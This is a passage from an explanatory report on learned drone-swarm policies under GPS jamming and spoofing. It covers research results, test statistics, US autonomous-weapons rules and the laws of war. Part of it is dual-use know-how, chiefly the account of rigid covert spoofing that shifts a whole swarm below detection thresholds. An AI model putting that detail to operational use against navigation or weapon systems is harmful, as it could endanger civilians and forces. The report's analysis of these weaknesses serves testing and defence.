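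A second teammate with known coordinates solves this, since the measurements to both teammates fix B's position and heading. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) analyses a related case, in which a vehicle with an inertial sensor measures only its distances to radio beacons. If no beacon has a known position, the vehicle's absolute position and heading remain undetermined. With one known beacon, only the heading remains undetermined, and a second known beacon determines it.

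### A shared picture learned from messages

In the StarCraft experiment, Sur, Raghavan and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogenous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained units to share what they saw without programming any of this geometry. At each step of the game, a unit does the following:

1. An encoder network compresses the unit's observation and its previous action into a short list of numbers, which the unit sends to the others.
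2. An attention network combines the incoming messages. It calculates a relevance score for each message, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum.
3. A recurrent network merges the result with its memory of earlier steps.
4. A decoder turns that memory into a picture of all units, friendly and enemy, with their positions and health.

The policy receives the memory as an extra input. Each unit sends its combined picture along with its own encoded observation, so news of a distant enemy can pass down a chain of units. Units could instead forward every message separately, but the number of messages could grow exponentially.

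During training, the simulator supplies the true positions of all units, shifted so that the receiving unit is at the centre. The decoder learns to convert another unit's view into the receiving unit's view. This conversion is easier in the game than it would be for real drones, because all units measure relative coordinates along the same north and east axes, with a perfect shared heading reference that nothing can disturb.

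When no unit had GPS in training, the error in the decoded positions still fell below 0.05 on a normalised scale in all three battles. This is a mean squared error, so a typical error could be as large as √0.05, or about 0.22. The "less than 5% error" in the paper's abstract therefore sounds more precise than it is. In one TigerClaw example, the decoded positions were accurate for friendly units but not for enemies beyond visual range. The positions are also relative to the receiving unit, so they can guide it towards an enemy but do not give the enemy's map coordinates.

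In Air-Ground Recon, the win rate was 0.97 with three message rounds per step and 0.33 with one. Slower information probably explains part of this gap, because extra rounds let information about the enemy travel farther within a step. It can't explain the whole gap, because plain QMIX had a win rate of 0.47 with no messages, so the one-round version probably trained badly as well. In TigerClaw, the number of rounds hardly mattered (0.85 with one and 0.87 with three).

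### Three drones lose their position together

Sometimes no vehicle in the team has a position to share. In *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)*, Horyna, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested this with three real drones that hovered using satellite navigation. At a chosen moment, all three switched to a controller that used only their positions relative to each other.

The researchers designed this controller by hand, so it is not a learned policy. Each drone finds a point 10 metres from both of its neighbours and flies towards it at a speed that increases with distance. Rangefinders measured height, and magnetometers measured heading.

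The drones kept their formation and did not collide, but the formation as a whole drifted 100 metres, at up to 7 m/s. Relative measurements cannot reveal such a drift. If every drone moves by the same amount *c*, the difference between any two positions stays the same:

( *xᵢ* + *c* ) − ( *xⱼ* + *c* ) = *xᵢ* − *xⱼ*

Horyna and colleagues prove that the team's common position and velocity are unobservable from such measurements. A learned policy in this team would still receive accurate positions for its neighbours, but its offset to a stored goal would be wrong by up to 100 metres.

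Staying together reduced the drift. In simulation, four drones without the method flew apart, and their average drift was much faster. A group of eight using the method drifted more slowly than a group of four, apparently because errors in the individual inertial sensors partly cancelled out.

The flight test was easier than real jamming because the drones calculated their relative positions from satellite navigation fixes that they shared by radio, with noise added to imitate a laser scanner. The test therefore shows that the estimator and controller work with measurements of that quality, but not that a small drone can obtain them in flight.

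### Outvoting a false position

If only some of the drones have false positions, the others can correct them. Dev, Madhwal and colleagues (2025), in *SwarmRaft*, adapted Raft, a method that groups of computers use to elect a leader and agree on shared data. Each drone sends the leader its reported position and its measured distances to the others. For each pair of drones, the leader checks whether

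| ‖ *z*(A) − *z*(B) ‖ − *d*(AB) | < tolerance

where *z* is a reported position and *d* the measured distance. A match counts as a vote for the drone and a mismatch as a vote against it. If the votes against a drone outnumber those for it, the leader discards its position and calculates the one that best fits its distances to the trusted drones.

The method needs at least 2*f* + 1 drones to tolerate *f* false positions. With five drones and two false positions, an unspoofed drone gets two votes for and two against, which is just enough to keep its position. A spoofed drone gets three votes against from the unspoofed drones and at most one for.

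In simulations with 3 to 17 drones, of which just under half were spoofed, the mean error after correction fell from about 19 metres to 0.28 metres as the swarm grew. The small swarms probably did badly because they had too few references. With three drones and one spoofed, only two trusted drones remain. The spoofed drone's distance from each of them defines a circle, and two circles usually cross at two points, which leaves its position ambiguous.

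SwarmRaft is better suited to partial than total loss of satellite navigation. If jamming removes every satellite position, the leader has only dead-reckoned positions to compare, and these can all drift. The method also fails if most of the positions are false.

### Spoofing that moves the whole team

An attacker can defeat these comparisons by shifting every drone's reported position by the same amount. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, August 2026) analyses an attack that does this slowly. The distances between the reported positions stay correct, so a check like SwarmRaft's does not detect the attack. Horyna's drones could not measure their common drift for the same reason.

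Park and Yoo tested two such checks in simulation. One did little better than chance at any drift speed. The other flagged 1.7% of attacks, although its threshold allowed false alarms in 5% of normal runs.

Software can reconstruct the shape of a formation from the distances between drones. To locate the formation, some of the drones also need an *anchor*, a position from a source outside satellite navigation, such as a camera that recognises known landmarks. One trusted anchor can reveal a shift shared by all the drones' estimated positions. Two can also determine the formation's rotation, and three that are not in a straight line rule out a mirror image. The software then fits the shape to the anchors, ignoring any that disagree with most of the others, to calculate every drone's position.

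The main test simulated eight drones running ArduPilot's flight software. The attack shifted their reported positions at 20 cm/s. All eight drones drifted about 10.1 metres, and no built-in alarm went off in any of the 20 runs. With anchors on four drones, the method estimated the positions of the other four with a median error of 0.39 metres.

A single drone can sometimes detect the attack without anchors. Park and Yoo built a monitor that tracks the gap between each satellite position fix and the estimator's prediction. It detected all 20 attacks at each speed from 2 to 20 cm/s, but raised a false alarm in one of ten normal runs. The alarm does not give the drone its true position.

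Anchors have limits too. If an anchor's own position can drift at a rate *γ*, an attacker can hide a slow shift behind that drift. For an attack that starts a quarter of the way through the flight, Park and Yoo found that the slowest detectable shift was about

*v* = 2.66*γ* + 1.3 cm/s

With *γ* at 1 cm/s, an attacker who stayed just below 4 cm/s could move the team about 2.4 metres in one minute. False anchors are another danger, as the recovery error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of the anchors were false and 2.27 metres when half were.

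The attack is also hard to carry out on a large team. According to earlier work that Park and Yoo cite, one transmitter can shift at most nine receivers without distorting the formation. Attacking a larger team would require several coordinated transmitters, and the distance checks could detect a distorted formation.

### When the radio links fail too

The main objection to sharing positions is that an enemy who jams satellite navigation will probably jam the team's radio links as well. SwarmRaft assumes that every drone can reach every other drone on time, and the recovery method by Park and Yoo relies on radio to measure distances. *Relative Localization of UAV Swarms in GNSS-Denied Conditions* (Lei, Ping and colleagues, 2025) uses the same signals to send messages and measure distances. This saves equipment, but a jammer that blocks those signals stops both functions.

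One response is to make the radio links between vehicles harder to jam. In *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues (2025) used QMIX to train simulated radios to choose their channel and power. Their jammer listens to one channel at a time and jams it when it detects enough power there. With ten pairs of radios sharing four channels, the learned policies delivered over 50% more data than two simple rule-based methods. With more channels and no fading, they came close to the best possible result. The experiment did not include navigation, and a jammer strong enough to cover all the channels at once would leave the radios no clear channel to switch to.

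Another response is to train policies to cope with missing messages. Jiang (2026), in *UC-PSRO*, simulated 25 drones that had to reach a defended target. During training, each link failed at random, with a probability that rose gradually from zero to 0.6. As the failure rate in the tests rose from zero to 0.75, the success rate rose from 35% to 62%. In a repeat with new training runs, it rose from 71% to 89%. The success rate of a policy trained without dropped messages rose from 27% to 35% in the first set of runs and from 36% to 44% in the second.

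It is odd that losing messages should help. Jiang suggests that training with dropped links made each drone act more decisively by itself, but did not test this explanation. The results also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points in the first set. A simple hand-written controller succeeded in every test, so the task hardly required messages.

Jiang's drones always received their correct position and offset to the target, the inputs that satellite jamming would corrupt. In an earlier version without the offset, every learned policy failed completely. Jiang also changed the reward when adding the offset, so the missing offset may not have been the only cause of the failures.

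A team can also do without messages if each vehicle senses its neighbours directly. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, trained a policy for this and flew it on five real drones, indoors and outdoors, without radio messages or satellite navigation. One drone, the leader, follows stored waypoints with a conventional planner. The others run the learned policy, which is not given the goal or the leader's identity. It keeps each drone near its neighbours and away from obstacles, so the group follows the leader.

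Each follower uses a laser scanner to measure the relative positions and velocities of up to six neighbours, which carry reflective tape. The scanner also provides an estimate of the follower's own position, but Choi and colleagues left it out of the policy's inputs because they expected a policy with coordinates to tie its actions to places on one map and fail elsewhere. The leader needs a position, which it gets by dead reckoning from its laser scanner and inertial sensor. If that estimate drifts, the whole team drifts with it. The team must stay close together because the tracking software ignores anything more than 10 metres away.

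*Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (Silveria, Marques de Araujo et al., 2026) describes a similar team programmed by hand. Three small drones circled a moving ground robot indoors, then surrounded a fourth drone that played the attacker. The three drones exchanged no messages and did not collide while circling the robot. They were too small to carry the necessary sensors, so a motion-capture system supplied their relative measurements, with added noise.

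These studies differ in what they removed:

| Study | Satellite navigation | Messages | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sur and colleagues | Removed after training | Working | Learned | Simulation |
| Jiang | Own position always known | Dropped at random | Learned | Simulation |
| Horyna and colleagues | Removed from control in flight | None by design | Hand-designed | Three real drones |
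| Silveria and colleagues | None from the start | None by design | Hand-designed | Real drones indoors |
| Choi and colleagues | None from the start | None by design | Learned | Five real drones |

Sur and colleagues list disrupted communications among the conditions their method withstands, but the test they refer to only reduced how far the units could see and left their messages intact. Choi and colleagues come closest to testing a learned policy on the loss of both satellite navigation and teammates' messages. Their policy never had either, however, so its flights show what a policy trained without them can achieve, but not how much worse a policy performs when it loses them.

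None of these studies trains a policy with satellite navigation and messages, removes both, and compares the result with a policy retrained without them. Adding the performance lost when each is removed alone could badly underestimate the loss when both are removed, because a drone without satellite navigation can still get its position from a teammate by radio, and a drone without a radio can still navigate by satellite, but a drone without either can do neither.

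## Testing and fielding learned policies where jamming is expected

Most experiments remove one input at a time and record how often the policy still succeeds. In a war, a drone can lose satellite navigation halfway through a mission, regain it for a few seconds and then receive a false position, all while its radio links are jammed. A developer who claims that a policy is robust has to test such combinations and count the harm the drone does as well as the missions it completes.

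### What a test has to cover

The basic comparison needs the three scores that separate unfamiliar-input loss from information loss, including one for a retrained policy. The signal can also fail in several ways, and each can expose a different weakness:

| Signal | What the policy receives | Weakness the test can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate throughout | A good position | Protection against jamming that harms normal flight |
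| Absent from launch | No position at any time | Reliance on coordinates |
| Lost in mid-mission | A good position, then dead reckoning | Drift, and poor handling of the change |
| Intermittent | A position that vanishes and returns with a jump | Erratic actions, or rapid switching between policies |
| Absent for part of a team | Accurate positions mixed with bad ones | Trust in the wrong teammate |
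| Suddenly false | A position that jumps | Failure to reject an obvious error |
| Slowly false | A position that drifts smoothly | Flight to the wrong place without an alarm |

The first row matters because a filter or robust training can make a policy perform worse when nothing is wrong. Testers should run the test in every row twice, once with the radio links working and once with them jammed.

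Tests should cut the satellite signal at random times. A drone that loses the signal ten seconds before arrival hardly needs it, so a test that always cuts the signal late will overstate how well the policy handles jamming. Tests should also include the vehicle's own state estimator and failsafe rules, since the autopilot may start to land before the policy can act.

Ranking policies by success rate alone can put them in the wrong order. Suppose one policy completes 80 of 100 jammed missions and brings the drone down in an empty field on the other 20. Another completes 85 but hits the wrong building on 5 of the remaining 15. The second has the higher success rate, but few commanders would choose it.

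### How many runs are enough

Testers can also use the margin-of-error formula from the StarCraft results to work out how many runs they need. At a success rate of 75%, the 95% margin of error is 3 percentage points with 800 runs and about 15 with 30 runs. A team that succeeds on about three-quarters of 30 missions can therefore conclude only that the true rate is probably between 60% and 90%.

Comparing two policies takes more runs than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain. With 800 runs each, the margin on the difference is about 4 points. An information loss of 3 points, like the one in the StarCraft battle Air-Ground Recon, would fall within that margin. Measuring the difference to within one point at success rates near 0.75 would take about 14,400 runs per policy. Testing both policies in a simulator with the same starting positions, wind and jamming can reduce this number,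 because less of the difference then comes from luck.

Rare and serious failures need a different calculation. If none occurs in *n* runs, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

*p*(max) = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 30 flights without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 flights without a serious failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single failure in 30 flights raises the limit to about 15%.

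These formulas assume independent runs, and flights on the same night past the same jammers are not fully independent. A standard correction is

*n*(effective) = *n* / [ 1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ* ]

where *m* is the number of flights per night and *ρ* is the correlation between flights on one night. With 30 flights over three nights and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is about 11, and the margin at a success rate of 0.75 grows from 15 points to 26.

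These results describe one trained network, and supporting a claim about a training method requires testing networks from several training runs. A military that fields one fixed network can test that network alone, but if the developer retrains it after a new kind of jamming appears, most of the earlier results no longer apply.

### What simulation leaves unproved

Seven signal conditions, each with and without radio links, make 14 tests. With two policies and 800 runs per test, that is 22,400 runs. At ten minutes per run, a single drone would have to fly continuously for more than five months, while a simulator can do the runs in parallel on ordinary computers. Most of the evidence, particularly on rare failures, therefore has to come from simulation.

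Testers can make the margin of error as small as they like by running more simulations, but that margin applies only to the simulated world. If the simulator replaces a jammed position with zeros, while the real receiver reports a position that wanders by 80 metres, more runs will not show how the policy handles the wandering position.

Even the strength of the jamming is hard to predict. *Developmental Test NAVFEST* (Johnson, Lee and Ascencio, 2018) describes a 2017 US exercise in which a military planning tool predicted that jamming at one small-drone site would be 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong as the satellite signal. The actual jamming was too weak to give the university team there useful data, and the team moved to another site. The tool is known to be unreliable near the ground, where small drones fly.

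The vehicle's own movements also affect reception. The wings and fuselage can shield the antenna from a jammer, and the shielding changes whenever the aircraft banks. Engineers at the exercise tried to estimate this effect for the F-22 fighter from the flight data but could not separate it from everything else that was changing. A learned policy's own turns may therefore determine when it loses the signal. A simulator that switches the signal off at preset times does not model this dependence.

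Live flights are most useful for checking the simulator. Engineers can record the outputs of the receiver and the state estimator during real jamming, then replay them to the policy thousands of times with different starting points and obstacles. But the recordings cover only the jammers, aircraft and flight paths in the live test.

An intermediate method feeds an artificial jamming signal directly into the aircraft's antenna electronics, so that none of it leaks into the surrounding area. The US Air Force had such a system in 2018, but Johnson and colleagues note that it worked with only a few types of antenna. Adapting it to other aircraft would probably have cost too much, so they tested in the open air.

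### A live jamming exercise

The exercise, called NAVFEST, took place at Edwards Air Force Base in California in August 2017. The Air Force set up 14 jammers across an oval about 40 nautical miles (74 km) long. The six largest each had an effective radiated power of about 165 kilowatts. At the most intense spot, the jamming was roughly three billion times as strong as the satellite signal. Eight military aircraft made 13 flights, and two universities made about 20 flights with small drones.

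Getting permission took almost ten months. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages US civil airspace, requires at least 150 days' notice. The jammers ran only from 1 to 6 a.m. to avoid airline traffic. The organisers had planned two weeks of flights, but they lost one week to a Marine Corps exercise and two of the remaining five nights to the Navy, which left three.

The team gave more than 120 emergency services a phone number to call to have the jammers switched off. Los Angeles air traffic controllers asked for a shutdown after an airliner on final approach reported a problem. The airliner was off course, but within normal error limits. On another night, the team stopped jamming without being asked when a medical helicopter carrying a patient lost GPS.

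The jamming also disabled the system that normally measures the true positions of test aircraft, because that system relied on GPS. The team used tracking radars instead, but only two were available each night, each followed one aircraft, and their accuracy fell with distance. Testers of a learned policy would face the same difficulty, and without a drone's true position they could not tell whether it had reached its goal or its navigation system had wrongly placed it there. Two radars would also be too few to track a team of drones.

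Aircraft at Edwards had already located the same set of radar reflectors on the ground thousands of times with good GPS, so engineers could repeat those runs under jamming and measure how much larger the errors became. This part of the design would suit learned policies well. The engineers also checked radar, data links, targeting equipment and simulated weapon releases, since all of these use the aircraft's position.

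The military results are classified. The university drones tested ways to locate jammers and to find a position from ground transmitters. Johnson and colleagues describe no learned control policy in any of the systems. The exercise used a narrower range of jamming than an enemy might, since the organisers left multiple jamming waveforms and layouts for the next event.

Few researchers can get live jamming data. An organiser of a shared test event, quoted in *Defense, academia test systems for GPS denial* (Ball, 2017), called such data "extremely difficult for academic labs to obtain" because of the coordination with the FAA and emergency services. Other US sites also offer jamming, but researchers must pay to move people and equipment there. Sharing one event helped because setting it up and running it cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

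A ten-month process for getting permission to jam is long compared with current fielding plans. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new US command for drones and other autonomous systems is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A team that began the permission process in December 2026 would switch on its first jammer at about that date.

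### What US rules require

The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. Its definition of failure lists jamming and spoofing as possible causes. If a weapon will face jamming, testing it only with a good satellite signal therefore does not meet the requirement.

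Several other provisions bear on learned policies:

- Testers must confirm that the software can be reprogrammed quickly on new input data, which for a learned policy would normally mean retraining.
- Changes made after the first operational tests need further testing. Each new operating state needs its own tests, and a mode for flying without satellite navigation would presumably count as one.
- An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the earlier approval covered.
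- Someone must monitor the weapon in service for changes in its surroundings or data inputs that could cause failures.

The directive does not specify a number of test runs or a maximum failure rate. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. One programme could therefore comply after 30 flights and another after 3,000.

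It also exempts unarmed vehicles, so it does not cover a surveillance drone that strays under jamming. Senior officials must approve most *autonomous* weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. *Semi-autonomous* weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, need testing but not that approval.

Jamming can blur the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The directive counts some homing missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker, the sensor that finds the target, will see only the chosen targets when it switches on. But if jamming puts the missile several hundred metres off position, the seeker may search a different area and lock on to something nobody selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse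 such categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so a weapon rushed into service should still be tested. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

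The directive may soon change. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June, or by early September, followed by a review every year. Public searches up to early December 2026 found no reissued version, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

The memorandum distinguishes reliability from robustness, which test reports often mix. *Reliability* is the ability to perform without failure under given conditions. *Robustness* is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not designed for. A policy that succeeds on 99% of flights with GPS and 40% without it is reliable with GPS but not robust. The memorandum does not mention jamming, but it called for standard methods of testing military AI within 120 days, and for a plan that includes an AI test range.

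In a letter, US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned the 90-day deadline and asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking US troops. He warned that foreign adversaries might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Spoofing is an obvious way to do that because it requires only a radio transmitter, not access to the weapon's software.

International rules are less developed. As of March 2026, international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Le Poidevin (2026) reported on 4 September that opposition from the US and Russia had put in doubt a document meant to prepare the way for international rules. In Geneva, 128 states were discussing the document under a UN weapons convention.

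### Position error and the laws of war

The laws of war require a force to direct its attacks at military objectives and to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. If a weapon steers to stored coordinates, the accuracy of its position estimate limits how well it can meet the first requirement.

Suppose the position error follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation *σ* to the east and to the north. The chance that the weapon lands more than a distance *r* from its target is then

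*P*(miss by more than *r*) = exp( −*r*² / 2*σ*² )

With *σ* at 5 metres, practically no weapon lands more than 50 metres from the target. At 20 metres, about 4% do, and at 40 metres, about 46% do. Striking a target 50 metres from a block of flats might therefore be acceptable with satellite navigation but unacceptable after one minute of dead reckoning on a cheap sensor.

Final guidance by camera reduces this danger because the weapon no longer hits an empty point on the map. But a wrong position can still bring its camera over the wrong street, where it may find a vehicle that looks like the target. The Belfer Center paper describes both outcomes for a jammed loitering munition, which may miss entirely or strike something near the target.

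Directive 3000.09 requires lawyers to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. If they rely on accuracy figures measured with a good signal, their conclusion may not hold under jamming. Whether an attack was unlawful because a weapon went astray depends largely on what the commander could have foreseen, and large position errors are foreseeable where the enemy jams every day.

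One safeguard is for the weapon to call off its attack when the estimated position error exceeds a limit based on the distance to the nearest civilians. This works only if the error estimate is accurate. Under spoofing, the state estimator can report an error of two metres when the actual error is half a kilometre.

### Failures in the field

The Belfer Center paper, citing Ukrainian intelligence assessments from 2024, reports that jamming in Ukraine has impaired Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, and the JDAM-Extended Range, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a GPS-guided glide weapon. Both use conventional guidance to steer towards stored coordinates, so these navigation failures provide no direct evidence about learned policies.

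Pilots in Ukraine still fly most drones manually until the target is in view, so learned navigation policies have had few chances to fail because of jamming. A lack of known failures is therefore weak evidence that these policies tolerate it.

When a drone with a learned policy strays, its records can help identify the cause. Investigators first compare the position the policy received with the drone's true path, which they may be able to reconstruct from radar, video or the crash site. If the position was wrong but the policy's actions were sensible for that position, navigation failed. Dutta and colleagues' outdoor flights were a mild example, because the policy flew competently to a point a few metres from the goal.

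If the policy instead made sharp or pointless turns once the position became invalid, it probably could not handle the unfamiliar input. Investigators can check by replaying the flight in a simulator with a plausible position in place of the invalid one. If the actions become sensible, better inputs or retraining might have prevented the failure. A third possibility is that the autopilot's failsafe had taken over from the policy. Investigators may be unable to tell these cases apart without a record of both the observations and the source of each command.

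### What to do when the position is lost

Designers have to decide in advance how the vehicle will respond to losing its position, because the radio links may fail too. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its operators intended must stop the attack or get further input from an operator, so it must stop if the links are down.

Stopping the attack does not settle what the drone does next. It is still in the air, possibly with a live warhead, and each choice carries a different risk:

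| Response | What it needs | Main risk when links are down |
|---|---|---|
| Land or ditch | Clear ground or water below | The enemy captures the drone, or a live warhead comes down near people |
| Loiter | Fuel, and a way to hold position | Wind carries the drone away, or jamming outlasts the fuel |
| Return | A heading and a rough position | The drone misses its base, or its own side shoots at it |
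| Hand over to a person | A working link | Impossible |
| Continue | A visible target or a good enough position | The drone strikes the wrong place |

Loitering makes sense if the interruption is likely to be short, but a drone that circles without measuring its position drifts with the wind. In a 5 m/s wind, it drifts 300 metres in one minute and 3 kilometres in ten minutes.

Returning takes the drone back towards an area where it last had a good signal, so it does not need much accuracy at first. A heading error of 5 degrees puts it about 870 metres off course after ten kilometres, which is tolerable if satellite navigation comes back on the way. If the signal never comes back, the drone may arrive over its own troops unable to identify itself by radio.

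Handing control to a person can work when only satellite navigation has failed, because the pilot may recognise roads and buildings in the video. But the pilot needs time to get oriented, and if that takes ten seconds, a drone flying at 20 m/s covers 200 metres.

Continuing without satellite navigation is reasonable when the drone is already tracking a target that an operator selected, but much riskier when it is flying to coordinates and still has several minutes to go. A sensible rule might therefore depend on the stage of the mission. For instance, the drone could return if the signal fails on the way out but continue if its camera is already tracking the target.

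A commander can also treat the decision to continue under jamming as a trade-off. Suppose the commander would give up 50 successful missions to avoid one strike on the wrong place. If the policy succeeds on 70% of jammed flights, continuing is worthwhile only if it strikes the wrong place on fewer than 0.70 / 50 = 1.4% of them. To show this at 95% confidence, testers would need at least 213 jammed runs without a wrong strike. Even if continuing is worthwhile by this measure, the law may forbid the attack.

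All of these rules depend on the vehicle detecting the problem. A spoofed drone may calculate that it is inside its permitted area when it is far outside. A timer that runs on the drone's own clock provides a crude check that false signals cannot affect. A drone with a top speed of 20 m/s over the ground cannot be more than 12 kilometres from its launch point after ten minutes, whatever position its receiver gives. Designers can use such a timer to limit how far a lost drone can go.

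The enemy will also learn what drones do when jammed. If they always turn back, a jammer is enough to defend the target, and if they always land, the enemy can collect them. A less predictable response would be harder to exploit, but also harder to test and harder for operators to anticipate.

### Does autonomy solve the problem or deepen it?

Supporters of autonomy see it as a solution to jamming. A remotely piloted drone depends on a two-way radio link, and once a jammer cuts the link, the pilot cannot see where the drone is going or steer it. A drone that makes its own decisions can keep flying without the link. It also transmits less, so the enemy has fewer signals to locate it by.

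The Belfer Center paper objects that autonomy increases the need for an accurate position. Its strongest evidence is the US Air Force's recent contracts for the software that will fly its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters. According to the paper, the contracts specify what the software must do but not how the aircraft should navigate without GPS or perform when navigation fails. The paper recommends that all US programmes for autonomous vehicles add requirements for both by fiscal year 2027.

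It proposes a *cascade*, in which the drone uses image matching first, then terrain matching, then magnetic matching, and finally inertial sensors alone. The paper illustrates this with loc8, a browser-based simulation. On a 25-kilometre route across Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea, under full cloud, image matching provided no positions. Terrain matching provided them at 31 of 44 checkpoints and magnetic matching at 10, together 93%.

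This result comes mostly from the simulation's assumptions. Terrain matching is given a 78% chance of success at each attempt, and magnetic matching 88%. If these chances are independent, the drone should get a position at about 97% of the checkpoints (1 − 0.22 × 0.12). Terrain matching should also work badly over an atoll, which is mostly water and low sand, as the paper says it does over flat ground. The author presents the accuracy figures as design targets, and the simulation includes no spoofing, so it illustrates the cascade but doesn't show that one would work.

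The objection matters most on long flights. A drone that must fly 100 kilometres to a set of coordinates needs to know its position instead of needing a link. A human pilot could make up for some of the lost position data by recognising landmarks, if the video still arrived.

Testers could measure this exchange directly by flying the same missions with a remote pilot and with a learned policy, each with satellite navigation jammed, with the control link jammed, with both jammed and with neither. If the Belfer Center is right, losing satellite navigation should degrade the policy's performance more than the pilot's, while losing the link should degrade the pilot's more. The flights with both jammed would show which is the better choice against an enemy that can jam both.
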